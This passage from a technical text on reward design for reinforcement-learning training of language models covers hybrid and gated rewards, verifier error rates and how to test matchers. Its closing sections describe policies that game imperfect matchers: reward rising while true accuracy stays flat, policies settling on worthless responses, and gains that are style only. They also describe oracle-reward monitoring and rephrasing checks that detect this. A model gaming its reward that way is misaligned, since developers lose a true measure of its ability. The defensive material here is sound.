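| Hard to verify | Hard to verify | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy to verify | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard to verify | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

HERO came first in every row. Its lead over the better of the two single rewards was smallest, at 1.7 and 2.3 points, after training on problems whose answers the exact check often can't recognise. Training on those problems with the exact check alone left the model slightly worse on the easily checked benchmarks than before. This fits the worked example, but a weaker 8-billion-parameter model gained more from HERO when the training problems were hard to verify.

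Most of the benefit seems to come from ranking the rejected responses. On the easily checked benchmarks, a version without ranking scored 59.4. Ranking only accepted responses raised this to 60.3, ranking only rejected ones to 61.4, and ranking both to 62.0. Narrow bands worked best when the training answers were easy to verify, while bands twice as wide worked best for the mixed set.

The soft score in such a combination can come from a language model with no additional training. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) add such a model's assessment of the reasoning to a reward for the right answer and format. The assessment is the average of the scores the model might give, weighted by their probabilities, rather than the single most probable score. With the assessment added, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model needed about 10% fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy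 on MATH.

This averaging removes ties but not errors. In one of their examples, a language model compared a correct solution to a programming task with a faulty one 100 times. With whole-number scores from 1 to 5, the correct solution scored higher 12 times and the two tied 88 times. With averaged scores on a 20-point scale, the correct solution scored higher 77 times and the faulty one 23 times. The finer score is better on balance, but in GRPO a tie between two responses does no harm, while a reversed order trains the policy in the wrong direction.

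### Alignment credit behind a gate

A gate gives credit for resembling the reference only to responses that pass another check. Dixit, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *ARCHER*, use one to train small models that solve mathematics problems with a calculator. The models write in a format that labels each action, such as planning, calling the calculator or answering. The reward is

R = 2 · correct + 1 · tool + 0.5 · process + 0.25 · alignment − length penalty

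The "tool" term rewards proper use of the calculator, and the "process" term covers format, verification and length. The "alignment" term depends on how many of the reference solution's actions and operations also occur in the response, and it counts only if the answer is correct or the tool score is above a threshold.

Because of that "or", a wrong answer can still earn alignment credit if the model used the calculator properly. The weights limit the effect. If each term is at most 1, a wrong answer can score no more than 1.75, while a right one gets 2 for correctness alone, before any length penalty.

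On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 85.96% with the full reward, 84.12% without the alignment term and 82.95% without the gating. Alignment without a gate may therefore be worse than no alignment, although the difference of 1.2 points is only about 15 of 1,319 questions. Dixit and colleagues also measured how well each part of the reward separates right answers from wrong ones. Given one random response of each kind, the alignment score ranks the right one higher 63% of the time, compared with 78% for the tool score and 50% for chance. Resemblance to the reference is therefore a weak sign of correctness, even when the steps have labels and the arithmetic is exact.

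### Testing a matcher before training

A designer can find many of these faults before training starts by scoring the policy's own rollouts. For example, one could sample eight responses to each of 100 problems and label all 800 by hand or with a trusted check. The problems should range from easy to hard, because an average over mostly easy problems can hide faults on the hard ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

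The 800 labels contain less information than 800 independent labels would, because errors cluster by problem. In one study of rule-based checkers, errors on eight responses to the same problem had an intraclass correlation of 0.53, where 0 means no clustering and 1 means that responses to the same problem always get the same verdict. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (8 − 1) · 0.53 = 4.7, which leaves the equivalent of about 170 independent labels. Using more problems with fewer responses each would measure the error rates better, but each problem needs enough responses to include both right and wrong ones.

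For a matcher that accepts or rejects, the designer then calculates the false-positive rate, the false-negative rate and J. For a soft score, the useful measure is how often a right response scores above a wrong one. The two responses should be to the same problem, as in GRPO. In the pharmacy group, the right response scores higher in two of four pairs, which is no better than chance. The designer should also repeat the calculation without the obviously wrong responses, since training will probably remove those first.

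Even if the matcher accepts none of the wrong responses in the labelled sample, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 3.5%. This is the standard 95% upper limit of 3/n, assuming that about half of the 170 effective labels are for wrong responses. Training can make these rare errors frequent if the policy learns to produce responses with the features they share.

Minimal pairs test for such weaknesses directly. For each reference, the designer writes one wrong response that differs from it by a single decisive detail and one right response in a different form. The matcher passes only if the right one scores higher. For the reference 3x − 5, the pair could be 3x + 5 and (6x − 10) / 2. The designer should report results separately for each type of change, such as signs, interval brackets, comparison operators, negations and names, because a good average can hide complete failure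 on one of them. If the matcher was trained on similar pairs, the test needs types of change that were absent from that training. The designer should also try responses that deserve no credit, including an empty one, a copy of the question, and a copy of the reference with the opposite conclusion.

### Monitoring during training

A matcher that passes these tests can still fail later, because the policy's responses change. Gupta and Joshi describe a reference-free verifier that rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. The designer should therefore label new rollouts from time to time.

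The most direct safeguard is to compute an oracle reward on a subset of problems that have a reliable check, such as thorough tests or numerical answers. The training program records the oracle reward and the matcher's score for the same responses but never trains on the oracle reward. If the matcher's score keeps rising over several measurements while the oracle reward stays flat or falls, training should stop and return to an earlier version of the policy.

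The measurements have to be frequent. In two experiments that Gupta and Joshi summarise, the reward and the real result diverged from about step 250 and step 450. In a third, policies settled on worthless responses within about 170 steps. Each measurement also has to include enough responses. With one response to each of 200 problems and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so a drop of two or three points could be due to chance. Using the same problems each time and several responses per problem reduces this noise.

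Another check is to have a language model rephrase the policy's responses without changing their content, then score them again. For one policy trained on scores for its reasoning steps, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared after rephrasing, so a large part of what it had learned was style. This check works without correct answers to compare against, which makes it useful for explanations and other prose.

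For prose, the oracle usually has to be a person. Adding language-model judges helps less than expected because they make many of the same mistakes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.
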